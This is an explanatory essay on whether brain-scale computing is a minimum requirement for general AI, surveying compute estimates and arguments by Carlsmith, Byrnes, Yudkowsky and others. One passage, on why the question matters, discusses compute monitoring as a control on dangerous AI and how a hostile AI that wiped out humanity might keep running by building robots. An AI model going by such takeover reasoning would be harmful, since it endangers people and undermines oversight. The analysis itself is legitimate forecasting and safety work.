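# Is brain-scale computing a minimum requirement for general AI?

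## The claim, and what it would take to prove it

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, means an AI that can learn and do nearly all the cognitive work that people can do. Estimates of the computing power it would need differ enormously. Because the human brain already does this work, forecasters have long estimated how much computation a brain performs, then asked when computers of that capacity will exist or become affordable. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this in the 1980s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil based well-known predictions on the same comparison. A stronger claim is that the brain's computation is a minimum, so an AI running on less could not be general.

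In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. The human brain is the only general learner that anyone knows of.
2. It performs about X operations per second.
3. Artificial neural networks, the kind of software behind today's leading AI systems, only approximate what the brain does.
4. Therefore a general AI needs at least X operations per second.

The conclusion does not follow from the first three steps as they stand. Steps 1 and 2 describe one system that works and how much computation it uses. Step 3 has to show that no other system could use less, and it is not obvious that it supports that claim at all, since engineers often approximate a process to save computation. Step 3 raises the requirement only if whatever the networks leave out is necessary, and if they can make up for it only with extra operations. More generally, the argument needs the unstated premise that the brain does its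 job with close to the least computation possible, or at least that nobody will find a way that uses much less. The wording also changes from "about X" in step 2 to "at least X" in step 4.

### Operations, memory and speed

Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of a long investigation into the brain's computation, describes a FLOP as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in something like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these per second. His examples are a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020 and performs up to 10^14 FLOP/s, and a supercomputer that cost about $1 billion and performs about 4×10^17. The numbers vary so widely that people in this field count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

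Anyone who claims that general AI requires "brain-scale" computing needs to say which estimate of the brain's capacity they mean, because commonly cited figures run from about 10^13 to 10^21 FLOP/s. A machine with 10^16 FLOP/s has a thousand times the capacity of a brain on the lowest figure and a hundred-thousandth of it on the highest.

Running compute is the FLOP/s needed to operate a finished system at about human speed. Without a fixed speed, there could be no interesting minimum in FLOP/s. A program that runs at human speed on one computer will also run on a computer with the same memory and a thousandth of the FLOP/s, but it will take a thousand times as long.

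Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce the system. Training involves running the system many times and adjusting it as it goes (DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero trained on about 5 million games), so training compute depends partly on running compute, though how strongly is unclear. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, notes that raising a child to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the compute of one year of that engineer's work, whereas the equivalent ratio for AI might be several hundred million, an estimate he attributes to Holden Karnofsky. He has no good explanation for the gap. The claim about the brain concerns running compute, since step 2 counts operations per second in a working brain, and even a firm minimum there would not settle how much compute training requires.

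Computers also need memory, and they need memory bandwidth, the speed at which they can read what they have stored. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers an extremely large neural network, with 10^18 parameters (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). At one byte each, the parameters fill an exabyte, and a connection carrying a trillion bits per second would need 90 days to read them once. More FLOP/s would not shorten that time. Ordinary chips have a milder form of the problem. Byrnes quotes Jacob Cannell's figure that graphics chips of about 2022 could perform up to 10^15 low-precision operations per second but could fetch only about 10^12 bytes per second from memory.

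In his full report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith assumes that memory, bandwidth and other resources are adequate. He warns that nobody can therefore tell from his figures which actual computers would be good enough. The same caution applies to a minimum, because refuting a minimum in FLOP/s would not necessarily refute a minimum in memory.

### Enough, and no less than enough

Let M be the least compute on which any general AI could run. One might try to prove two quite different things about M.

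One working system that uses F proves an upper bound, M ≤ F, even if it is inefficient. A lower bound, M ≥ X, is a claim about every possible program, including those nobody has written. Working examples cannot prove it, because each shows only how much computing one design uses, but a single example that uses less than X disproves it.

Carlsmith explains the difference with a bridge. Someone wants to build a bridge over the local river and wonders whether they have enough bricks. They count the bricks in the only such bridge that exists and find 100,000. They now know that 100,000 bricks are enough. They do not know whether 60,000 would be, because counting the bricks in one bridge does not show the fewest a bridge could be built with.

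The bridge comparison also raises a problem for step 2. If the old bridge is made of steel, one can work out a number of bricks that would do the same job, but no single number of bricks is equivalent to the steel. Brains do not perform floating-point operations in any obvious sense, so Carlsmith estimates how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can perform, rather than how many the brain is equivalent to. His best-known result is that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, given the right software. This is a probabilistic upper bound, so using it as the X in step 4 treats a sufficient amount as a required one. Carlsmith himself notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount is sufficient than that it is strictly required, and that the true minimum could be lower than all his estimates.

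Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, are very sceptical of early general AI, yet they insist that proving a technology will not happen requires showing that every configuration of it fails, "including those you have not yet imagined." Their example is a 1920 *New York Times* editorial which held that spaceflight was impossible because a rocket in a vacuum has nothing to push against. Its writers had Newton's laws right but had not thought of a rocket pushing against its own expelled propellant.

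It may still be possible to prove a floor, because mathematics or physics can sometimes rule out all designs at once. Measurements of the brain might also help in one way, which Carlsmith credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano in the Open Philanthropy report but does not pursue. Christiano expected that for at least some tasks, the brain's method is close to the most efficient possible and uses most of the brain's resources. Both parts are needed for a floor near brain scale. If the brain is nearly optimal at a task that occupies a hundredth of it, the floor for that task is about a hundredth of a brain. If a task occupies the whole brain but the method is wasteful, the brain's computing doesn't establish a floor. Together, the two parts would make data about the brain bear directly on M, but the first is itself a floor claim about a smaller task, and someone would still have to prove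 it.

The phrase "lower bound" can mislead in the older literature. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) gave a lower bound of 10^14 operations per second for the brain and an upper bound of 10^17. The upper bound assumes that every neuron is simulated individually, and the lower bound assumes that programmers can replace whole groups of neurons with something that needs less computation. His lower bound is therefore the computing power needed for an efficient imitation of the brain. He did not argue that every design below 10^14 must fail, and did not need to, because he was estimating when the hardware would arrive.

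### Three versions of the claim

People who say that general AI "needs" a brain's worth of computing may mean any of three things.

The boldest version, the *strict floor*, is that no possible program could be a general AI with less compute than the brain uses. Kurzweil has come close to saying this. In *One Half an Argument*, an essay on the website Edge, he called the requisite hardware capacity "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence in a machine, and *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by AI Impacts, quotes nearly the same words from his 2005 book. Read literally, "necessary" means a strict floor. But Kurzweil was conceding to critics that hardware is not enough, and defending a plan to learn the brain's methods and run them on computers, so he may have meant only that this plan needs the hardware. A single general AI running at human speed on less compute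 than the brain uses would refute the strict floor. So would a sound proof that such a program exists, even if nobody could ever write it.

The *practical floor* is the more modest claim that any general AI built with foreseeable methods will need at least X FLOP/s. Wright and colleagues, who want engineers to build hardware for far larger neural networks, make an argument of this type. The brain has roughly 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, and real neurons behave in much more complex ways than artificial ones, so human-level intelligence may take 10^15 parameters, or perhaps even 10^18 or 10^21. The largest current models have about 10^12. "Do we really expect 10^12 parameters to be enough?" they ask. But they also say they do not know whether future AI will need such large models, and they count parameters, not FLOP/s, so their argument supports a minimum for memory at least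 as much as one for computation.

To refute the practical floor, someone would have to build a system that needs less computing, or find a method for building one that engineers can see how to carry through. A proof that such a program exists would not be enough. Carlsmith calls this condition "findability constraints", meaning limits on what training and engineering could actually produce, and he notes that it raises many further questions about which systems people could find and how. The practical floor also depends on the date, because what was foreseeable in 1998 differs from what is foreseeable in 2026.

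The brain's figure can also serve as an *anchor*, meaning the centre of an uncertain estimate with room on both sides, rather than a minimum. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use it this way. They call the brain "the best starting point we have" for judging what a human-level AI will require, but add that early systems may need far less or far more. One general AI that needs far less computing than the brain does not refute an anchor, any more than one short man refutes an estimate of average height. To refute it, a critic has to show that the needs of AI systems bear no useful relation to the brain's, that some other reference point predicts them better, or that the answer lies far outside the stated uncertainty.

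Let P be the least compute needed by any general AI that people could find with foreseeable methods. These systems are a subset of all possible general AIs, so P cannot be smaller than M. If M is at least X, then P is too. Proving the strict floor would therefore prove the practical floor, and refuting the practical floor would refute the strict one. The practical floor does not imply the strict one, because M could be below X even when P is not.

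Suppose X is 10^15 FLOP/s, and a mathematician proves that a general AI could run on 10^12 FLOP/s but that finding the program would take longer than the age of the universe. The proof would refute the strict floor, but not the practical floor or the anchor, a forecast for buildable systems centred on 10^15. If a company instead built a general AI that ran on 10^14 FLOP/s, it would refute both floors, but the anchor would look fairly accurate, having missed by one order of magnitude in a field where estimates span eight. A forecaster can therefore do well using the brain as a guide without having shown anything about a minimum, and an argument against the minimum may not change the forecast.

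### What depends on the answer

The figure's most familiar use is to predict when general AI will arrive. If general AI cannot run on less than X, it cannot arrive before computers that supply X. Training involves running a system many times, so a system that needs more computing power to run also tends to need more to train. But having computers that supply X would not guarantee general AI. As Carlsmith stresses, a computer with enough capacity does not come with the software, and the resources to train a system may remain out of reach long after the resources to run it become cheap.

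Byrnes gives four other reasons to care about this question. He defines human-level AI more strictly than usual, as AI that could invent new science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could, but his reasons also apply to less demanding definitions.

One is cost. Some people dismiss general AI because they think running it would take an exorbitant amount of hardware and electricity. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who put the brain's computation near the top of the published range, estimated that a system matching it would cost about $1 million per hour on 2023 chips. They took $25 per hour as the threshold for transforming the economy. Byrnes thinks a single gaming computer would probably be enough.

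Another is monitoring. Some hope that regulating and monitoring computing could stop anyone from building a dangerous general AI. That is more plausible if the system needs a data centre with thousands of high-end chips than if it can run on a desktop computer.

Byrnes also asks whether a hostile AI could manage without people. An AI that wiped out humanity would have to keep its power on and make replacement parts, presumably with robots. A small surviving outpost could perhaps expand by building robots from scrap if each robot needed only one high-end chip to control it, but it could not if each needed 10,000.

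His last reason concerns chips that already exist. According to an influential argument, discovering general AI early is safer because there is less hardware for it to spread to at once. This surplus hardware is called "compute overhang". If modest hardware is enough for general AI, the overhang already exists and hurrying gains little.

Byrnes considers two objections. The first is that larger systems will always beat smaller ones, so perhaps only the balance between big and small actors matters. He replies that the ability to start a pandemic, for instance, depends on an absolute level of skill, and that powerful actors may fail to defend against one even with better AI. The second is that perhaps only the first general AIs matter, and these will be so inefficient that they barely run on the largest clusters. He doubts they will be that inefficient, since most experiments happen on smaller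 machines, and adds that people would still have to deal with the efficient versions that came later.

Which version of the claim is true matters a great deal for monitoring. A strict floor would permanently guarantee that no leaked program or future discovery could bring general AI below X, although cheaper chips could still put X within more people's reach. A practical floor lasts only until someone finds a better method. An anchor offers no guarantee, and a regulator who set a threshold at its central value would be accepting a substantial chance, perhaps an even one, that general AI could run on less computing power than that.

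## The argument from the only known example

The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, so the amount of computing it does is a reasonable first guess at how much general AI needs. Treating that guess as a minimum depends on two further ideas, both somewhat persuasive.

Evolution gives one reason to think that general intelligence needs about as much computation as a human brain. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo writes in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* that a brain ten times larger would have required ten times the energy, reduced our ancestors' mobility and made birth harder. Over millions of generations, natural selection therefore favoured any change that gave the same abilities with a smaller brain. If a general learner could run on a thousandth of the computation, we might expect some lineage to have evolved one.

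The other argument is about imitation. Artificial neural networks keep a few features of the brain, mainly simple units joined by adjustable connections, and drop most of the rest. If the dropped features are useful, a network has to make up for them with cruder parts, which should take more operations. On this argument, machines that imitate the brain imperfectly will be less efficient than it is, which is a reason to say that general AI needs at least as much computing as the brain, rather than about as much.

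### What one example can support

A working brain proves that general intelligence is possible and that the brain's computation is enough to run it. It also gives a rough estimate of what other designs might need, which could be too high or too low. Suppose the brain and some future AI are two random draws from the same pool of workable designs, and nobody knows which needs less computation. The chance that the AI needs less is then one half. The brain would be the minimum only if it needed the least computation of any design in the pool. If the pool holds a thousand designs, the chance of that is one in a thousand. The existence of billions of working brains doesn't change these odds, because they are all copies of one design.

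The brain is not a random draw from the possible designs for general intelligence, and evolution gives us a reason to place it towards the end of the range that needs less computing. It is hard to say how far towards that end, because selection acted on energy, survival and reproduction, and only indirectly on the number of operations. Evolution also worked by modifying animals that already existed, so it could not start again with a better plan or different materials.

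Byrnes describes two schools of thought on how efficient AI could be compared with the brain. One holds that AI should eventually be far more efficient, because evolution is short-sighted and hardly selected at all for writing code or inventing technology. The other holds that evolution filled the brain with finely tuned machinery, as if it had trained a learning algorithm on millions of lifetimes instead of one, and that programmers will take a long time to match it. Byrnes mostly rejects the second view, because he thinks a small team could find whatever tuning is necessary by trial and error. But he has limited sympathy for the first. When people propose cleverer ways to organise intelligence, he usually thinks the brain already works that way or does something better. He guesses that leaving out functions an AI could do without, such as smell, saves perhaps a factor of two.

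He is more uncertain about the effect of the material. A method that is awkward for neurons may suit silicon chips, or the reverse. He thinks the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, is largely a workaround for slow nerve signals. If he is right, a large share of the brain's neurons are there because of a limitation that chips do not have.

Neither school treats the brain as a strict minimum. The school that admires evolution's work predicts only that engineers will do worse than the brain for a long time.

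Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use the brain as a starting point for estimating how much computing "transformative" AGI would need. They define this as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They put the brain at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, a very high estimate, and spread their probability evenly over requirements from a hundred-thousandth of a brain to 100,000 brains. If each factor of ten in that range is equally likely, there is a 50% chance that the AI will need less than a brain and a 30% chance that it will need less than a hundredth of one. They give these odds even though they think transformative AGI by 2043 is very unlikely.

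### The molecule-level copy

Someone who insists on a minimum can fall back on asking how anyone knows that less would work. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, includes a dialogue in which a character keeps asking this. It opens in 1988, with Yudkowsky arguing with an imaginary Hans Moravec, who has estimated the brain's computation at 10^13 operations per second, and Chris Humbali, an invented champion of intellectual humility. Humbali points out that the brain is the only proof that general intelligence can exist. He suggests that the only way to get it in a computer may be to simulate the brain "neurotransmitter-by-neurotransmitter", which would take far more computation than Moravec allows. "What if it's true? How can you know?" he asks. A bystander objects that nobody would seriously argue this, and two of the others shout back that people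 would.

If having only one example of general intelligence is a reason to think that an AI must do whatever the brain does, we have to decide what that includes. It could be nerve impulses, the chemistry inside each cell, or the motion of individual molecules. The amount of computing required depends heavily on this choice. Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy cites estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom for simulating a brain at different levels of detail, which range from 10^15 FLOP/s for a coarse model of networks to 10^43 FLOP/s for the random behaviour of single molecules. Having only one example doesn't show which level of detail is necessary. Anyone who stops at nerve impulses must already believe that the finer detail is dispensable, and then it is fair to ask whether some of the impulses are dispensable too.

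Yudkowsky grants that uploading a particular person might require simulating the brain's chemistry. For general intelligence to require it too, every simulated flow of molecules would have to contribute to intelligence, and the design would have to be impossible to simplify, which he finds absurd. He takes seriously the possibility that forecasters have overlooked a computationally demanding process in the brain, and he discusses long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of connections between neurons, as a candidate. Neuroscience does produce surprises of that kind, but he does not expect it to show that the brain is as computationally efficient as any general intelligence could be.

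If long-term potentiation turned out to need a great deal of computation, the estimate of X would rise. An AI would not necessarily need more computation, because other designs might not need the same process. Only a discovery about the brain's efficiency would make X a minimum requirement.

### Compute and knowledge

Yudkowsky's main reply is that the amount of computing general AI requires depends on how much its builders know about cognition and computer science. In the dialogue, he says the timing of AGI depends on the growth of computing power, the growth of relevant knowledge, and how much computing is needed at each level of knowledge. The first can be read off a graph, and the second is much harder to measure. About the third, he says, "we know almost nothing."

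Let R(K) be the least compute with which people with knowledge K could build a general AI. As K grows, R(K) falls or stays the same, because people who learn something new can still use their old methods. R(K) can never fall below M, the minimum over all possible programs. P, the minimum for foreseeable methods, is R(K) when K is the knowledge that people can foresee reaching.

The brain shows that M is no greater than X. It does not establish the value of R at any level of knowledge, because evolution produced the brain without knowing how to design one. Yudkowsky calls the brain a single, not very useful data point about how much computing evolution needed, using methods very alien to ours. R could fall from far above X today to far below it in fifty years without any change in the brain.

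Humbali accuses Yudkowsky of hypocrisy for professing ignorance while predicting "confidently" that a good enough designer could build a mind as powerful as a human one with fewer useful operations per second. The two positions are compatible because Yudkowsky is confident about M and ignorant about R. His confidence about M rests mainly on the fact that chips perform sequential operations much faster than neurons, and on his view that biology wastes a great deal of energy. His reply that nobody knows the function is enough to defeat an argument that the brain gives its value, but it does not show that the value is low, now or soon. Someone who believes in a practical floor for independent reasons can accept everything he says about the function.

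Yudkowsky's second argument is meant to discredit the comparison altogether. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that an AGI should use 20 watts, or that it will arrive once computers can draw that much power. If people object that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways, he answers that they also use computation in completely different ways. He thinks forecasters find the comparison of operations more persuasive only because they know less about how brains and chips use operations than about how they use energy.

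The comparison with the brain's power use is a good argument against treating the brain's computation as a minimum. If the brain's use of a resource were always a minimum for general AI, 20 watts would be a minimum too, and it is hard to think of a reason to believe that. The comparison is less convincing as an argument against using the brain as a rough guide. Two machines can run the same program with the same number of operations and use very different amounts of electricity, so the number of operations is more closely tied to the method than the wattage is. If AI systems used methods similar to the brain's, they could need a similar number of operations while using a different amount of electricity. Yudkowsky thinks the methods are too different for the brain to serve as even a rough guide. In his view, an AGI might use less hardware than a human brain or more, and there is no good reason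 to put the median estimate at the brain's level.

Humbali does offer a looser version of the argument: Moravec's estimate should at least persuade us that AGI is unlikely on a supercomputer that does ten million operations per second, and that it would probably already exist if supercomputers could do ten quintillion. That range spans twelve orders of magnitude, and Yudkowsky remarks that it is easier to be right by coincidence with ranges so wide. The lower end is also a millionth of Moravec's figure for the brain, so even this cautious reading of the evidence leaves room for AGI far below brain scale.

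### Copying a machine and doing its job

The point about imitation remains. If neural networks only approximate the brain, perhaps they need extra computing to make up the difference.

Copying a mechanism on different hardware does take a lot of computation. Byrnes gives the example of multiplying two numbers on a laptop. The laptop can multiply them directly in a few clock cycles, or it can simulate a pocket calculator's chip, transistor by transistor, as the chip multiplies them. The simulation gives the same answer but takes orders of magnitude longer, because the laptop has to track how thousands of transistors, wires and capacitors affect one another from moment to moment.

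In December 2025 he added an example from video games, drawn from a 2011 article in *Ars Technica*. The Super Nintendo, a 1990 console, generally ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer writing a perfectly faithful emulator, a program that makes a PC behave like the console, struggled to get it to run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, whose clock was a thousand times faster. Yet in the 1990s people played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs, using emulators that cut corners. Some games needed special patches and the picture did not always match the original in every pixel, but the games were recognisably the same. Clock speed is only a crude measure of computation, but perfect fidelity raised the clock speed needed by a factor of about 120. Another program simulates very old games down to the last transistor, and in 2011 even the fastest computer available could not run *Pong*, from 1972,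 at its proper speed that way.

Even the emulators that cut corners used a clock about eight times faster than the console's, so a rough imitation of a machine can need more computing power than the machine itself. That fits the idea that approximation takes extra work. But an emulator still has to behave enough like the console to run its cartridges, while someone who only needs to multiply numbers can ignore the calculator entirely. The question for general AI is whether engineers have to imitate the brain in a similar way or can solve the same problems by any method.

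Yudkowsky notes that neurons are also inefficient at imitating computers. They could presumably be arranged to add 16-bit whole numbers exactly, but because synapses are noisy, this would take more synapses than a chip needs transistors. Nobody infers that a chip needs at least as many parts as a brain to add. If computers and neurons are each inefficient at imitating the other, the resources needed for the imitation reflect that mismatch and are very little evidence of how difficult thinking is.

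Neural networks are usually trained to approximate tasks, not the brain. A program compares the network's output with a target, such as the next word of a text or the correct label for a picture, and adjusts the network to reduce the error. People wrote most of the text, so a language model does learn to imitate something that brains produced, but training never compares the model with the brain's wiring. When mathematicians say that a network "approximates" a function, they mean that its outputs are close to the function's, not that it is a simplified model of the brain.

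Carlsmith builds his investigation around the same distinction. He treats a task as a relationship between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a difficult software problem and producing working code within an hour, or reviewing a *Nature* submission within a week about as well as an ordinary reviewer would. The system does not have to do these things the way a brain does. If it did, someone would have to decide how brain-like it must be, and he doesn't think that problem has an obvious solution. Too weak a requirement would have no effect, while a very strict one would raise the compute estimate for reasons unrelated to performance.

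If only performance matters, the fact that networks differ from the brain is not in itself a reason to expect them to need more computation. A defender of the minimum can still say that multiplication is an unfair example, since computers were designed for arithmetic and people are bad at it, and that the brain's methods may be hard to improve on for the things people do well. That may be true, but the defender has to show it for those abilities, because it does not follow from the fact that networks are approximations.

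A commenter on Byrnes's essay accepted his figure of about 10^14 spikes through synapses per second (each is the arrival of one nerve impulse at one connection) but objected that this activity is very sparse, meaning that few connections are active at any moment. He argued that graphics chips run neural circuits in a fundamentally different way, so one cannot simply match the brain's count against a chip's advertised speed. This is a good reason to be careful when comparing a brain with a particular chip, but it applies to systems that run brain-like circuits, not to an AI that uses some other method.

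Byrnes reduces the brain's figure by roughly a factor of 100 to allow for the difference between simulating neurons and programming their learning methods sensibly. He says he is stating this without justification. The calculator and the console make some reduction plausible, but we can't work out its size from them.

### Birds and planes

In the late nineteenth century, birds were the best working example of heavier-than-air flight, as brains are now of general intelligence, and the machines people proposed resembled birds only loosely. Kokotajlo stages a debate between two characters, Shorty and Longs, once about AI and once about flight. In the AI version, Shorty thinks that brains are giant neural networks, so general AI should be possible once artificial networks are as large and train for as long. Longs objects that real neurons probably learn by another method, that other cells in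 the brain may matter, and that brains can reassign tasks after an injury. In the flight version, Longs objects that birds flap while the machines have fixed wings and propellers, that air seeping between the feathers may be crucial, and that nobody understands how a buzzard soars without moving its wings.

Each objection based on birds was reasonable at the time, but people still managed to build aeroplanes. Kokotajlo suspected that the deciding factor was the engine's power-to-weight ratio. His research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected figures for engines of the period, in which this ratio rises over the decades and powered flight arrives at around the time that engines matched bird muscle. People did not fully understand how birds fly when they built those aeroplanes, and apparently there is still no full theory of flapping flight.

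He thinks that evolution would have produced a complicated, efficient brain even if a simple, wasteful one could do the same things. His explanation relies partly on the same demands of a large brain that seemed to support a minimum. An animal can't carry ten times the neurons or spend ten times as long in childhood, so selection favoured clever special-purpose machinery. An engineer with enough electricity could use a simpler, less efficient design. He also suggests that some of the brain's complexity may keep animals interested in surviving and reproducing rather than contribute to intelligence. The brain would therefore look much the same whether or not intelligence required its complexity, so the complexity is almost no evidence that intelligence requires it.

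According to Kokotajlo, an argument from some feature of the brain has to show both that general AI needs the feature and that engineers will not work it out soon after they have enough computing power. He tries this with the brain's ability to learn from little data. An AI that ran companies or designed chips would have to learn quickly, and although larger networks learn from less data, the improvement may not be enough to catch up with people. He thinks this argument has the right form, but it does not persuade him. He suspects that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly from birds' energy efficiency and their control in the air. Aeroplanes turned out not to need the efficiency, and control was easier to achieve than it looked.

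His comparison weakens the case from imitation, but it supports using the brain as a guide more than one might expect, because powered flight came roughly when engines reached birds' power-to-weight ratio. The graph doesn't establish a practical minimum, though, because the power needed depended on what people knew in 1903. In 1977 a cyclist pedalled the Gossamer Condor, an extremely light aircraft, around a figure-of-eight course, despite delivering far less power for their weight than the Wright brothers' engine did. Better materials and aerodynamics had lowered the requirement. Conversely, Kokotajlo notes that with engines a hundred times more powerful for their weight, even very crude designs would fly. Yudkowsky describes the same trade-off between resources and knowledge, but for flight we have historical evidence of part of it.

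Kokotajlo calls a single technology weak evidence, and says he would like to see a thorough study of other attempts to build something with an obvious biological counterpart. He had the hypothesis before the data, which counts in the hypothesis's favor, but we can't tell from one success how often such predictions fail.

### If AI is partly a copy of the brain

The history of flight can also support a closer link between AI and biology. The essay *Brains Planes Blimps and Algorithms* argues that AI is more like a brain than an algorithm, just as a plane is more like a bird than a blimp. The Wright brothers spent a lot of time studying birds, helped to develop simple models of how their wings produce lift, tested them in wind tunnels and built gliders from what they learned. A plane's wing has no feathers and does not flap, but it is still recognisably a wing. On this view, the designers of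 neural networks have also kept something important from the brain, so the brain's computing requirements should be a better guide to AI's than to those of an unrelated machine.

Jacob Cannell has developed this argument into the most direct reply to Yudkowsky's claim that brains and AI are too different to compare. He argues that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, is in part reverse engineering of the brain. In his view, it doesn't matter much that evolution and human research work differently, because research that fully reverse-engineers the brain arrives at the same design, which needs similar amounts of computing and data. In *Brain Efficiency* he adds an economic argument. If brains are extremely efficient, then AGI "necessarily becomes neuromorphic or brain-like", because that is what affordable intelligence looks like under the laws of physics. He concludes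 that AGI would use computing and data in predictable, brain-like amounts, that approaches based on reverse engineering should succeed, and that approaches unlike the brain should fail. He counts the success of deep learning as evidence for this view.

The reply considerably strengthens the case for using the brain as an anchor. If the methods overlap, the brain and the AI are not unrelated designs, and Yudkowsky's comparison with 20 watts loses much of its force. But the overlap is partial. Engineers took the idea of units and connections from biology and, as far as anyone can tell, train them by a method that brains do not use. Even a complete copy would show only that the brain's design requires about X computing power, and the copy's makers could then start simplifying it.

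Cannell's argument yields a minimum only if the brain makes close to the best possible use of computation, which a single example cannot establish. Most of the debate about the brain's efficiency concerns energy, but a brain could use energy very efficiently and still perform many operations that a different program would not need. The success of deep learning does not establish this premise either. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* pointed out that if brains and current networks are about equally efficient at some task, this is weak evidence against a better algorithm that differs from both. Two related designs that use similar amounts of computation may share the same inefficiencies.

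The single example supports brain-scale computing as an anchor for estimates, with a wide margin on both sides. It doesn't support a strict minimum, whether people count spikes or molecules. Brain-scale computing could still be a practical minimum for a time, and Byrnes, who expects general AI to need little computing, describes two ways this could happen. He worries most that researchers will miss a principle the brain uses, one that isn't strictly necessary but cuts the computation by many orders of magnitude, and will make up for it with scale. He thinks it less likely that they will find a needlessly complicated method in which only a small part matters. Something like this happened with "attention", the technique at the centre of today's language models, which researchers combined with other components until a 2017 paper showed that they could drop them. In either case, the AI would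 need more computing than the brain until somebody found the missing principle or identified the superfluous parts.

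## Neuroscience estimates of how much the brain computes

The claim that general AI needs at least as much computing as the brain requires an estimate of how many operations per second the brain performs. Neuroscientists can count neurons and synapses and record how often some of the neurons fire, but no instrument measures the brain's FLOP/s. Researchers must also judge which events in the brain matter for thinking and how many arithmetic operations could stand in for each one. Large differences in these judgments explain most of the gap between the lowest and highest published estimates.

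The most thorough attempt is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the Open Philanthropy report behind the figure of 10^15 FLOP/s. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried several methods. He most trusts the "mechanistic method", which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's working parts. His "functional method" starts from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, at least roughly, and scales up to the whole brain. He also used the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit on the computation required.

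### Counting spikes

A neuron receives signals through branches called dendrites and sends its own along a fibre called the axon. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down the axon to the synapses. There the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that raise or lower the voltage of the next neurons. Carlsmith assumes that a cell contributes to a task only through the signals it sends to other cells. If that is right, a model that turns incoming signals into the same outgoing signals as the cell can leave out most of the cell's internal chemistry.

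He begins with the number of spikes that arrive at synapses each second. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, and most estimates put the average at 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, for a total of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. The average firing rate is harder to establish. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and Bostrom's 1998 estimate used 100 as the average. But electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. On one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent.

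To estimate how often neurons fire, Carlsmith relies most on the energy that spikes use. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the human cortex has enough energy for an average of about 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. Even when he chose all his assumptions to lower the energy needed for spikes, he got only 0.94. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and an average of 13 would take more than the whole body uses. Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 spikes per neuron per second. Multiplying that by 10^14 to 10^15 synapses gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second.

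Carlsmith next estimates how much computation each of these events requires. In the simplest model, it is one FLOP. A spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, and a computer can simulate this by adding one number to another. The numbers need not be precise, since published estimates of how much a synapse can store range from a fraction of a bit to about five bits, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough.

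Real synapses release their chemicals unreliably, but a computer can imitate this randomness with little computation. The effect of a spike also rises and fades over some milliseconds, and the timing may influence whether the receiving neuron fires. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP per spike for this alone, although two of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought a model could summarise it easily or ignore it. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP per spike through a synapse, which widens the range for the synapses to between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s.

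This estimate counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. A simulation that updated every synapse once a millisecond, including inactive ones, would make 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, and each update would take some number of operations. Carlsmith regards updating inactive synapses as an engineering inefficiency, not as something the brain's tasks require. Current hardware often performs operations on zeros, though, so a real machine might not avoid this extra computation.

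Each neuron must also combine its inputs and either fire or stay quiet, and the amount of computation this takes depends on the model. In a comparison that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich published in 2004, the "integrate-and-fire" model took about 5 FLOP per millisecond of simulated time. It adds up the inputs, lets the total leak away, and fires at a threshold. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the membrane, took about 1,200 FLOP. Simulating 10^11 neurons would take 5×10^14 FLOP/s with the simple model and about 10^17 with the detailed one. Updating the simple model less often would reduce its figure further. The neurons therefore need not take more computation than the synapses, and Carlsmith's overall range, which also has to cover learning, remains 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

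He finds this range plausible but far from established. It assumes that everything else in the brain adds little computation, including hormone-like chemicals that spread between cells, direct electrical connections, and glia (non-neuronal cells that may do more than maintenance). Several earlier estimates, made by multiplying the number of synapses by firing rates, fall between 10^12 and 10^17, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because any flaw in the method would affect them all.

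No one has been able to test the method on a complete nervous system either. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. Better instruments might not be enough. The neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied their field's standard methods to a simulated 6502, a 1970s microprocessor, in which they could observe and alter anything. They found interesting patterns in the data but could not work out how the chip processes information.

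### Scaling up from the eye

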